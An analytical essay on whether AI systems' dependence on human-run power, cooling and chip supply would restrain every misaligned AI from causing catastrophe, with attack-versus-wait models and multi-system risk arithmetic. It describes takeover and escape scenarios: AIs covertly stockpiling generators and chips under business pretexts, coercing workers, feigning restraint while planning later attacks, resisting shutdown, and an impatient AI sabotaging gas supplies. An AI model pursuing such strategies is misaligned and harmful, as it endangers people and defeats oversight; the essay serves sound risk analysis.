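# Why dependence on human-run infrastructure must restrain every AI system, not just most of them

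## What AI systems need from people, and why that might restrain them

Present-day AI systems run in data centers, buildings full of specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that take electricity from the grid. People operate the power plants, replace dead parts, mine and ship the raw materials, and make the next generation of chips. Some writers on AI risk find this dependence hopeful because they think it would give even a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human ones, a selfish reason not to destroy humanity.

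A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, gives one of the plainest versions of the argument. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. The post concedes that people could lose in this way but doubts that the AI would win, since it would soon stop too with nobody left to run the grid or make GPUs. It argues that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI). The restraint that would follow is called infrastructure deterrence, meaning that the AI holds back because harming humanity would cut off the power, repairs and chips that people supply.

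### How long the machines would run unattended

Without people, electricity would probably fail first. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, an answer to a reader of the newspaper column The Straight Dope, the power engineer Una estimates how long North American power plants would keep running. Coal plants need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, so many would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines might hold their pressure for one to three days. A nuclear plant might last from a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric plant days or weeks. But the plants share a grid, and the failure of some can shut down others, so Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada would lose power within 24 hours.

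That estimate is an informed guess from when coal still supplied 51% of US electricity. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also puts the limit for fuel-burning plants at 24 hours. Both sources are articles about zombies, so they are weak support for an exact figure. The order of magnitude seems safer, since the blackout of August 2003 shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours, even with operators working to stop it.

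Data centers have their own backup power. Batteries cover short interruptions, and most operators rely on diesel generators for longer ones, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) lists enough fuel on site for up to 48 hours. Most untended generators would stop within a day or two, according to a National Geographic article, because nobody would be there to refill the tanks or check the oil. However, the same article says a small local grid with solar or wind power, batteries and automatic controls might run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. Its example is a grid that supplies a town, and a large AI data center would need far more power, but a data center with such a supply could keep running after the public grid failed.

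Cooling leaves less room for error. One rack of recent Nvidia chips draws more than 120 kilowatts, and air cooling stops being workable above roughly 35 kilowatts per rack, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). Operators therefore pump liquid past the chips. Vertiv, which sells backup power for these pumps, says in *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* that if they lose power, a chip can reach its thermal limit in under a second and force a shutdown. An engineer in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* warns that a very brief loss of flow can slow the hardware or permanently damage it. Cooling could continue for a while without people, since pumps run as long as they have power and operators install spares, but a bad leak would eventually need a technician.

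Broken hardware is routine. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 GPUs, lists 17 failures in 55 days. It also cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours, and an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every half hour. Many of these need only a restart, which software can handle. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform that ran jobs on up to 2,144 AI chips, where the average time to recover an interrupted job fell from 2.52 to 0.16 hours over five monthly readings. But the main delay in repairing the broken machines was the servicing schedule of outside suppliers.

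*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. If all those failures were permanent and nobody repaired them, a cluster would lose between a fifth and almost half of its machines in a year. The real loss would be smaller, because some failures clear by themselves. An AI could presumably keep running in reduced form on the machines that still worked, as long as they had power.

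Replacement chips are the hardest of these needs to meet and take the longest to supply. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Making a new one requires high-purity quartz from specialised mines, silicon wafers, lithography machines to etch them, and transport between the stages. Only a few firms, spread across the world, can do each step, and much of what their engineers know is not written down.

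Because these time limits differ so much, an AI that meant to do without people would not have to replace everything at once. It would need a reliable power supply within days, but it could use stockpiled chips for years before making its own, if it were confident that it could replace the rest later.

### When the dependence would end

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, defines when this dependence would end. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AI systems together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain them. The population is self-sufficient if, were every human to drop dead, the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". Staying switched on for a few years is not enough. She explains in the full post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that ability alone is not enough either.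 An AI might be clever enough to run a power plant through robots, but if people still do that work and nobody has built the robots, the population is not self-sufficient. AIs that killed everyone before this point would also destroy themselves.

Nothing close to this exists yet. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures AI's dependence on people by how much output would fall if people stopped working in a given sector. In every major sector of the economy, it would still fall by 100%.

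Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

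Lee's main reason is that progress in the physical world is slow. Six years earlier, he had seen sidewalk delivery robots working well and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. Humanoid robots lack anything like a human hand, and they break down. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor can't replace a worker. Even with a good prototype, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He also points to unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. An AI that inherited those factories could face the same problem.

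Cotra tentatively thinks robots are held back more by their brains than their bodies, and AI companies are improving the brains. Chip production already falls short of demand, so there is a financial incentive to train AI systems on what the engineers in Taiwan know, and a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. She also considers it possible that very advanced AI systems could do without humanoid robots by designing tiny self-replicating machines modeled on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades.

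Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They distrust that trend because it starts from almost nothing and most of the robots can't yet do much useful work. If demand leaps at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5–3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. At a steady 10 million a year, building Lee's 100 million robots would take a decade. But output would probably keep growing, especially once robots helped to build robots, which Denain and Rivière mostly leave out. Manufacturing limits therefore fit a delay of a decade or two better than one of 50 years. Lee's longer dates require robots to stay clumsy or fragile, and the production figures don't show whether they will.

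The dependence could also shrink greatly before it ended. Cotra and Lee both discuss a stage at which AI does the thinking and directs people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks even this would take tens of millions of people, which is also Cotra's guess for how many sustain today's AI. Cotra finds it plausible that the number could fall to thousands, in which case a small group of coerced people or willing helpers might be enough. An AI in that position would still need some humans, but it would have much less reason to spare the rest.

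### Restraint without a threat

"Deterrence" is a slightly misleading word here, because it usually means that one party threatens to punish another for some action, and nobody is threatening the AI. A diver doesn't need the crew to warn him against cutting his own air hose. Similarly, the AI would hold back because of its own forecast of what would happen to its power supply once the people were gone.

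This restraint has an advantage over a threat, because nobody has to discover the AI's plan or be willing to retaliate. But it depends on what the AI believes and wants. An AI that wrongly expects its robots to keep the grid running will not hold back, however fragile the grid is. One that underrates its robots may hold back for longer than it needs to. And an AI without long-term goals might not mind dooming itself, as the AI Impacts post acknowledges.

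Dependence also restrains an AI only from harms that would disrupt the infrastructure it needs. An AI could steal, blackmail or help to rig an election without losing power. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical work for them. Infrastructure deterrence gives an AI a reason to keep those workers alive, but not to leave them free.

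Dependence on people might restrain an AI from causing a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity or stops industrial society from working, with extinction as the extreme case. But it might not prevent every catastrophe. Una also considers a slower disaster, in which utilities see the staff shortage coming and could cut off some areas to keep others supplied. Coal plants have perhaps 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, and nuclear plants could run for a year or more before refuelling, so a catastrophe with enough survivors might leave some data centers working for months. However, Lee points out that the necessary workers live all over the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine, and a disaster far from any data center could still cut off a part that AI needs. It is unclear how many deaths the supply chain could withstand. Cotra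 would like someone to map the whole production chain and find out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs.

### Most systems and every system

The AI Impacts post is about a single AI. If only that AI can cause a catastrophe, its restraint is enough to prevent an AI-caused one. When many AI systems can each cause a catastrophe, preventing one requires all of them to hold back, not just most. If ninety-nine out of a hundred such systems hold back because they see that they need people, the hundredth can still cause a catastrophe.

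An unrestrained system is an AI system that is able to cause a catastrophe and that infrastructure deterrence does not hold back. Dependence on people can keep humanity safe by itself only if no such system exists, because the harm from even one would fall on everyone, including the other AI systems on the same grid. Systems may differ in their goals, in how far ahead they care about outcomes and in how well they judge risks, and some may face replacement or compete with rivals. The need for human-run infrastructure may therefore restrain some dangerous systems and not others.

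An AI system here means a model, or a group of its copies, acting on one set of goals. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If they all work toward the same end, they are one system, and shutting down a few has little effect because the others keep running. A lasting power failure would stop them all. Copies that come to act on different goals, perhaps because of different instructions or further training, count as different systems. A company with a single model on the market could therefore be running several AI systems, and any of them that could cause a catastrophe would have to refrain from doing so.

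## The case that dependence restrains any AI able to do great harm

Dependence on people may restrain every AI system able to cause a catastrophe. The argument is that any such system would need people to keep it running, would be clever enough to know this, and would have better ways to get what it wanted than causing one. AI Impacts and others have argued for parts of this, mostly with a single AI in mind, and these parts can be combined into an argument about all such systems.

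### Why an AI could not be sure of surviving alone

The AI Impacts post, from spring 2023, also appears on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. The newsletter from AI Impacts (2023) for that quarter credits it to a staff member, Jeffrey. He discusses the power grid first, then chip-making, which depends on unwritten skill that other organisations have struggled to copy. An AI that killed the people who do this work would have to take over all of it.

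Jeffrey accepts that a capable AI might manage without people. But it couldn't be confident of that until it had tried, and if it killed everyone first, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Better robots would lower the risk but not remove it, because the work takes more than physical ability. Most people can't do a chip engineer's job, even though their hands could make all the same movements.

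The AI could practise first, but people would notice that much more easily than a lie about its goals, because a chip factory or a power grid is hard to hide. People might even ask an AI to show that it could reproduce itself, for example by designing self-replicating spacecraft, but AI Impacts considers this an obviously dangerous request. The AI could also try to enslave or persuade the workers it needed until it had learned their skills. But it would have to win over all of them, in many countries, which seems much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.

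The claim that practice would expose the AI is the weak point. Chip makers and robotics companies have good commercial reasons to let AI do more of this work, so an AI could gain much of the experience it needed by openly doing its job. One commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it overstates the obstacles because it never considers how an AI would try to get around them. Another comment is about what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI run without people, since an AI might hold that kind of job within a decade or two. An AI in that job could presumably order generators, solar panels and spare chips, and give ordinary business reasons for all of them.

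Even so, practice of this kind would take years and depend on people choosing to automate the work. The AI would still have a reason to wait, but it seems doubtful that people would get a clear warning while it waited.

### Trade and law as the better option

If an AI is only waiting until it can do without people, its dependence on them just delays the danger. The argument for restraint is stronger if the AI also does better by leaving people alone. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI models, has argued that it usually does.

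Barnett thinks an AI can behave well without sharing human values. Suppose someone hires an AI that cares only about paperclips. If the AI can earn a wage and keep it, it can do the work and spend the money on paperclips, and both sides gain. A more capable AI would earn more and so have less need for violence. A takeover could fail, and the AI might then be shut down. The plan could also be discovered early, and every ally the AI recruited would make that more likely. Even a successful war destroys wealth that the winner could have traded for.

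He adds that AIs would have their own stake in the law. They need stable rules to make long-term plans, and newer models will eventually make each of them obsolete. An AI that joined in robbing people because they were weak would set a precedent for stronger AIs to rob it later.

A critic replied that a single AI might steal anyway, expecting its own theft to have little effect on such a norm. Barnett answered that no single AI could get away with robbing humanity, so many would have to act together, and as a group they would have reason not to. This is a fair answer about property, but it works less well for a catastrophe if one AI could cause it alone.

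Barnett makes an exception for an AI with far more power than the rest of the world combined, other AIs included. He has also put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if transformative AI arrives this century. His argument relies on arrangements that mostly don't exist yet. No AI can now own property or enforce a contract in its own name, and wages that go to its owner give it no reason to behave well.

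Countries also sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off, because they misjudge each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this standard account of war to AI with broadly human abilities and finds both problems especially likely. People have trouble measuring what an AI can do, and they can't see how it reaches its decisions. Its promises are also hard to trust, since an AI that grows stronger every year may be able to break an agreement next year that it has to keep now.

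Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, tries to show that restraint could survive without law or trade. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce. It is too strong to punish, and people have nowhere to flee. Each period, it can take everything or only part, which Thompson calls taxing. If it takes everything, it gains *S* once, but people then produce less, and it gets only *s* in each later period. If it taxes, it gets *T* every period, where *T* lies between *S* and *s*. A discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values the next period compared with this one.

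The value of taxing forever is *T*/(1 − *δ*), and the value of taking everything is *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI does at least as well by taxing when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, let *S* be 100, *T* be 40 and *s* be 20. The AI then taxes if *δ* is at least 0.75. If taking everything also cut off the AI's own power, it would get nothing afterwards, so *s* would be 0 and a *δ* of 0.60 would be enough. Dependence on people for survival therefore restrains AIs that are too impatient for the ordinary argument to apply.

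Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it doesn't age and can keep backups. This argument is less convincing than the algebra, because backups are useless without power and because an AI that could exist for a thousand years would not necessarily care what happens in that time.

He also considers an AI with a single chance to steal. People could then produce only what they need to live on, leaving little to take, and a sufficiently patient AI would pay in advance for anything more. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people can neither punish nor escape it.

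Two features of Thompson's model limit what we can learn from it about catastrophes. When there are several AIs, people can flee from one to a rival that takes less, but this assumes that each AI can rob only the people in its own area. Nobody could escape a pandemic or the collapse of industry that way. Thompson also treats a self-sufficient AI as a separate case, in which it would have little reason to steal but might do great damage in pursuit of something else, and people would have to pay it to stop.

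### From one AI to every AI

Barnett, Thompson and AI Impacts all leave room for exceptions. To cover every AI able to cause a catastrophe, their arguments need two broader claims.

The first argument is that almost any goal requires a working civilization. An AI that wants to prove theorems needs chips to run on, and so does one that wants to make money. A power failure would stop the work of both, so even an AI that doesn't value its own life has a reason to prevent one. AI systems with quite different goals would therefore share a reason to protect the same grid. However, this holds only for goals that take time, because an AI that cares about nothing after a certain date has no reason to keep the power on past it.

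AI Impacts has a partial answer for such cases. People usually fear that an AI would kill everyone because control over resources helps with nearly any long-term goal, and people are in the way. An AI without long-term goals lacks much of that motive, while one that cares about the distant future has a reason to spare the people it depends on. This step does more than any other to extend the argument to every AI, but an AI with less reason to attack may still have some.

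AI Impacts concedes that intelligence doesn't rule out murder-suicide, since some people kill others and then themselves. Its post says this problem still deserves attention, though it seems smaller than killing for power. An AI that killed everyone before it could look after itself would be doing something similar, and few long-term goals would give it a reason to. This is somewhat reassuring about one AI with unknown goals, but among a large number of AIs, even a rare motive might turn up.

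The second claim is that an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe could also see what would follow. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* writes that an entity with that much strategic skill "would likely foresee this". If so, nobody has to teach the AI restraint or check for it, because an AI without that foresight couldn't cause the catastrophe.

### A simple model of the choice

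The position can be put as a comparison between attacking and waiting. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any measurement. An AI attacks if

*qG* + (1 − *q*)*B* > *W*.

Here *q* is the AI's chance of surviving without people, and *G* is what it gains if it survives. If it doesn't survive, *B* is what it achieves before the power fails. *W* is the value of waiting, including gains from trade and from any better opportunity later.

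Suppose that *q* is 0.05, *G* is 100, *B* is 0 and *W* is 30. Attacking is then worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 and waiting is worth 30, so the AI holds back even though a successful attack would be worth more than three times as much as waiting. With the other numbers fixed, attacking is the better choice only if *q* exceeds 0.30, six times the chance of survival assumed here.

These numbers hold only if the attack works. It might not, especially if the AI were only slightly smarter than people. A virus probably wouldn't kill everyone, and the survivors could shut down the data centers. If the attack worked only half the time and the AI got nothing when it failed, attacking would be worth 2.5, and *q* would have to reach 0.60.

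An AI can value waiting for very different reasons. One AI might put *W* at 30 because it expects to earn a good living within the law. Another might also put *W* at 30 because it sees a one-in-three chance of later being able to attack with a *q* of 0.9, and a third of 90 is 30. Both AIs hold back today, but the second intends to attack later. They are identical in the model, and it might be impossible to tell them apart by their behaviour.

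The restraint therefore holds despite small errors about *q*, but not large ones. The case covers every AI only if waiting is the better choice for each one, whatever its values for these four terms. Even the baseline result depends heavily on whether 0.05 is a reasonable figure for *q*.

### Living off what people left behind

Some writers think an AI's chance of surviving alone is much higher than it looks, because it wouldn't have to keep the modern economy going. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines that everyone has suddenly died, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip attached to a solar panel and controls two robots. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scavenged parts.

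Byrnes doesn't see what would stop this. Solar panels can last for 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them clean and cool. Houses and data centers would hold a huge stock of both. Robots that students can build for $20,000 already vacuum and cook when a person steers them, and one robot could repair another. The AI would eventually have to make chips, but it could use a simpler method than today's factories. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits and are far easier to build than the most advanced lithography equipment. They are too slow to be profitable, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them and accept the slow production.

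The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects to the assumption that an AI would let the grid crash. The AI could shut parts of the grid down in an orderly way, store energy in advance, or run in a data center with its own power plant, and this would have to work in only one place in the world. Gwern doesn't think an AI would choose this course if it had a better one, and compares it to chemotherapy, which nobody wants but some people need. Another commenter, jimrandomh, points out that an AI could attack before it was able to make chips, as long as it was confident that it could make them later. Fuel would also last longer if only data centers were still using electricity.

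One critic of Byrnes replied that robots, panels and chips all depend on long supply chains and would wear out within weeks or months without them. The critic added that the grid would fail within days, so the AI would run out of power before it could rebuild anything. The critic also suggested, without giving a calculation, that AIs with little computing power and fewer easily reached resources might need 300 to 3,000 years or more before they could keep producing robots. When Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario had its own solar power, the critic agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

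That concession matters, but it covers only an AI that starts with off-grid power, working robots and very modest computing needs. Byrnes's example relies on a future AI that needs about one chip to match a person. Today's systems are far from meeting these conditions. A household solar panel produces roughly 400 watts in full sun, so a current 120-kilowatt rack would need about 300 panels at noon, and several times as many, plus batteries, to run through the night. Many home solar systems also switch off when the grid fails. Byrnes thinks a skilled engineer could easily get around that, but the AI would need a robot to do the rewiring, and the robot would need power first.

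Wear is a slower problem than the critic suggests. At the failure rates IBM reported, between 5% and 30% of a cluster's machines would still work after five years, even if every failure were permanent. An AI that ran its chips gently might keep more. If it started with millions, it could have enough left to keep running. The robots are a bigger concern because they would have to clean the panels and replace broken parts from the first week, and if the last robot broke down, the AI would have no way to repair it.

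The two sides also treat the odds differently. Suppose survival requires ten separate steps and the AI has a 90% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all ten is about 35%, just above the tipping point in the model. At 85% for each step, the chance falls to about 20%, and the AI should wait. It therefore matters a great deal that the AI hasn't tested its skills. But Gwern's point about needing only one place raises the odds. Ten independent sites, each with a 5% chance of lasting, would give the AI a 40% chance that at least one did. In practice, the sites would share many weaknesses, such as clumsy robots, so the true figure would be lower.

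The figure of 0.05 therefore looks high for an AI that attacked today without preparation, but it could be far too low for one that had spent some years acquiring solar power, spare chips and decent robots, even though that AI would fall well short of the self-sufficient population that Cotra describes.

### Whether destructive power brings foresight

The claim that an AI would gain power and foresight together is plausible for some kinds of attack. An AI that devised and carried out a plan to kill nearly everyone would have to think many steps ahead, hide what it was doing and anticipate how people would respond. It would be odd if its plan left out who would run the power plants afterwards, since present-day chatbots can already explain that problem.

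But an AI could know that it depends on human-run infrastructure and still fail to act on that knowledge. The commenter who expected a capable AI to foresee its own ruin also expressed doubt, because AI systems so far have been superhuman at narrow tasks while failing in ways that people don't. Another commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* looks for the weakest system that could do the most harm, and thinks an AI that can cause a disaster but can't protect its own interests might come sooner than a strategic one. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and manages to seize computers, communications and power. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right people, but nobody is left to answer.

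This example is invented, but it shows why an AI could be able to cause great harm without being able to foresee the result. Causing harm may take skill in one area, such as biology or hacking, while foreseeing the result takes knowledge of how the whole economy works. An AI might also need little skill of its own if it could use weapons or tools that others had built.

An AI would also find it harder to predict whether it would survive a catastrophe short of human extinction. Any capable AI could work out that it wouldn't last long today if everyone died. But nobody knows how many deaths the chip supply chain could withstand, so even a very intelligent AI could misjudge a smaller catastrophe. If it meant to kill a tenth of humanity, or to disable one country's industry, it might wrongly expect its own data centers to survive.

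More capable AIs would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would also be more likely to survive an attack they launched, because they would be better at improvising repairs, directing robots and rebuilding supply chains. Dependence should therefore most reliably restrain AIs that can see they need people but can't yet replace them. A less capable AI might do great harm without realizing that it needs people, and a more capable one might correctly conclude that it could manage without them.

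## The case that one unrestrained system is enough

Even if dependence on human-run infrastructure restrains nearly every AI system, people could still be in danger, because a single exception is enough to endanger them. People who argue this way need to show only that at least one system is likely to escape the restraint.

In the simple model of the choice between attacking and waiting, an AI attacks if *qG* + (1 − *q*)*B* > *W*, where *q* is its chance of surviving alone, *G* is its gain from survival, *B* is the value of what it achieves before the power fails, and *W* is the value of waiting. If *q* is 0.05, *G* is 100, *B* is 0 and *W* is 30, attacking is worth 5 and the AI waits. Any one of four things can reverse this result. An unusual goal can make *B* large, a short planning horizon can make *q* irrelevant, poor judgment can make the AI overestimate *q*, and desperation can lower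 *W*.

### Goals that don't require survival

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why survival helps with most goals: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". But the AI needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. The same is true of any goal that is complete once a particular event has happened, unlike earning money or running a city, which takes continuous effort.

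Suppose such an AI would achieve most of its goals before the power failed, so that *B* is 80. Attacking is then worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 80 = 81, against 30 for waiting, even though the AI expects that it will probably not survive. Attacking is the better choice whenever *B* exceeds about 26. If the attack worked only half the time and failure brought nothing, attacking would still be worth about 40.

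An article in TIME gives an example of this. People ask an AI to create a universal vaccine for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. The AI works out that the virus mutates inside people, concludes that fewer people would make its job easier, and designs a vaccine that also increases infertility or mortality. If its only goal is to eliminate the virus, it won't need a power grid afterwards. However, the AI would have to take its instructions absurdly literally, and current chatbots already understand what such a request means.

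Such a goal could more plausibly come from a person who wants everyone dead. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith imagines a terrorist who removes an AI's safeguards and uses it to create and release new viruses. This is now his greatest worry about AI, although he isn't a biologist and doesn't know whether it is possible. He largely accepts that more powerful systems would be restrained, since he expects an AI that could fully control the physical world to see that peaceful coexistence is a better bet than genocide. The terrorist's AI doesn't make that comparison, because it is carrying out the plan of someone who doesn't mind if the power fails.

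Some researchers have proposed building AIs with the goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest making shutdown an AI's only final goal. They think this would remove some of the usual reasons for an AI to seek power and would help people notice dangerous abilities. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, would use the goal as a failsafe. Shutdown would be the AI's main goal, but its makers would make that hard to achieve and give it ordinary work as a second goal. The AI would do the work unless it was stronger than its makers expected, in which case it would switch itself off.

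Conitzer warns that an AI whose goal is to be shut down must not achieve it by blowing up the world, or by first creating other powerful AIs to make sure that it stays off. A permanent power failure would satisfy this goal, so the AI's dependence on the grid could give it a reason to attack the grid. A designer might rule that out, but training doesn't always produce the goal the designer intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how an AI trained to shut down might come to value the steps toward shutdown instead, and stay on to keep taking them.

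It is therefore hard to predict how much an AI would value its own survival. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the assumption that advanced AIs would resist shutdown, and says it needs more defence before it can support fears about human extinction. The same doubt applies to infrastructure deterrence, because an AI that wouldn't mind people switching it off might not mind a power failure either.

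### Counting only the first months

An AI's planning horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes, which is different from the length of the tasks it can complete. An AI could manage a five-year construction project and still care only about its results for the current quarter.

An AI might gain 1 unit of value a month by waiting, or 5 a month after an attack until its electricity runs out. If the electricity lasts three months after the attack, attacking brings 15 in total. Waiting brings 120 over ten years, so an AI that cares about the whole decade waits. An AI that cares about only the first six months would gain just 6 by waiting, so it attacks. With these numbers, an AI attacks if it cares about less than the next 15 months.

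If an AI's horizon ends before the power fails, *q* drops out of the model. The AI does equally well over the months it cares about whether or not it is doomed, so *G* equals *B* and the left side becomes *qB* + (1 − *q*)*B* = *B*. Showing this AI that it couldn't run a chip factory would change nothing, because it doesn't care about the years in which it would need one.

An AI would be unlikely to have three months of power if everyone died at once, unless it had its own supply. This is more realistic in a slower disaster, where survivors could keep some power plants running on the fuel already there. Suppose an AI trades energy on behalf of an investment fund and cares only about the fund's profit at the end of the quarter. It bets that gas prices will rise, then sabotages gas shipments. Prices jump within days and the fund makes a fortune. The shortage spreads to power plants, fertiliser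 and food, and the following winter the AI's own data center loses power. The AI could have predicted all of this, but nothing after the end of the quarter affected its choice.

Thompson's model gives the same result. With the earlier numbers, an AI whose discount factor is below 0.60 takes everything at once, even if it gets nothing afterwards.

AI companies might have good reasons to build impatient systems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under fairly innocent-looking conditions, an AI will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The more patient the AI is, the more it will sacrifice to do this. An impatient AI should therefore be easier to switch off, and it has less reason to spend years plotting. But it also has less reason to protect infrastructure it will need later. A developer that makes an AI less patient to make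 it easier to control would therefore also weaken infrastructure deterrence.

### Misjudging the odds

An AI that wants to survive and cares about the distant future might still get the odds wrong. If it believes *q* is 0.5, it values an attack at 50 and prefers attacking to waiting. A system is reckless if it accepts, or fails to see, a high risk of destroying what it depends on.

The error behind such a belief might not be very large. Suppose that survival takes ten separate steps, and the AI has a 74% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all ten is about 5%. If it estimates its chance at each step as 93%, it will put its overall chance at 48%. An error of 19 percentage points per step therefore makes the whole plan seem about ten times as likely to succeed as it is.

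For example, an AI might run a chip factory for three years and see from its records that robots complete 98 of every 100 jobs, while technicians help with the other two. It concludes that it could manage alone if it accepted slightly lower output. But the technicians also do unrecorded work on their own initiative, such as tightening a fitting because it sounds wrong. Without them, small faults build up until the factory stops, when no technicians are left to ask for help.

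A careful AI would allow for gaps in its records, and AI Impacts is right that untested skills are a reason to wait. But the AI would have to know how much it doesn't know, which is a separate ability from chip-making or hacking.

An AI could also destroy what it depends on without choosing to attack anyone. In Noahpinion, Smith notes that nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of that software fairly soon. People would lose the skill to repair it. He cites a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who coded by hand. He thinks people would begin to starve within weeks if the machines stopped.

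Smith is mostly worried about sabotage, but a bad update from a well-meaning AI could stop the same machines. Stored food would probably last longer than he suggests, and people could repair some of the machines by hand. If the failure were bad enough, though, the AI would lose the people who run its power plants without ever comparing attacking with waiting, so no value of *q*, *B* or *W* would prevent this. Knowing that it needed people would help only if it made the AI test the update more carefully.

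### Whether an indifferent AI would have a motive

An AI that doesn't care whether it survives has less reason to seize power or resources. AI Impacts makes a similar argument about AIs without long-term goals. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) argues that an AI that doesn't resist shutdown would probably do only limited damage, because people would switch it off as soon as they noticed it behaving badly. An AI indifferent to its own survival might therefore seem to lack the motive and the time to cause a catastrophe.

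But an AI can be indifferent to its own survival and still care a great deal about something else, such as the goal a terrorist gave it. If its plan takes six months, it has a reason to hide and resist shutdown for those six months, but no reason to protect the power grid after that. People who tested whether it generally minded being shut down might find that it didn't, and miss the danger.

Switching off an AI also doesn't stop harms that continue without it, such as a virus that is already spreading. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* mentions that an AI might create other agents elsewhere before it shuts down, and that people could find it hard to measure whether it had done so. An AI could also break the food supply by accident, without any motive to do so.

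Still, the objection has some force, because indifference to survival probably makes a deliberate attack less likely, even though it removes the restraint. *The AI apocalypse myth*, a post that argues for peaceful coexistence, accepts that "suicidal AIs" might attack, but expects the majority of AIs and all of humanity to fight them. This argument relies on defence and concedes that dependence wouldn't restrain every AI. If such systems are rare, the danger depends on how many AI systems there are in total.

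### The arithmetic of many systems

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that system *i* causes a catastrophe because dependence fails to restrain it. The chance that this system doesn't fail is 1 − *p*ᵢ. If the systems fail independently of each other, the chance that none of them fails is the product of all these numbers, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The table applies this to groups of twenty systems and then shows what happens if their failures are linked. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers are only examples.

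| Twenty systems | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 18% |
| One at 50% and nineteen at 0.1%, independent | 51% |
| One at 1% and nineteen at 0.1%, independent | 3% |
| About 1% each, with half the risk from a shared cause | 10% |
| 1% each, perfectly correlated | 1% |

If twenty independent systems each carry a 1% risk, the combined risk is almost one in five. With a hundred systems, it is 63%. When one system is far worse than the rest, however, it accounts for nearly all of the danger. If one of twenty systems carries a 50% risk and the others about 0.1% each, the combined risk is 51%. Making the other nineteen perfectly safe would lower it only to 50%, while reducing the worst system's risk to 1% would lower it to 3%.

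The systems in the second row have an average risk of about 2.6%. If all twenty had that risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 41% instead of 51%. For any given average risk, the chance that at least one independent system fails is lowest when all the systems are equally risky. A survey showing that AI systems are well-behaved on average would therefore be of little use unless it also showed how much they vary.

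The total risk also depends on what the 1% describes. If each system has an independent 1% chance of failing every year, twenty systems have an 87% chance of at least one failure within a decade. But the 1% might instead describe uncertainty about a fixed trait, such as whether training gave a system a dangerous goal. A system without that goal wouldn't become riskier each year, so the total risk would grow mainly as companies released new systems or retrained old ones.

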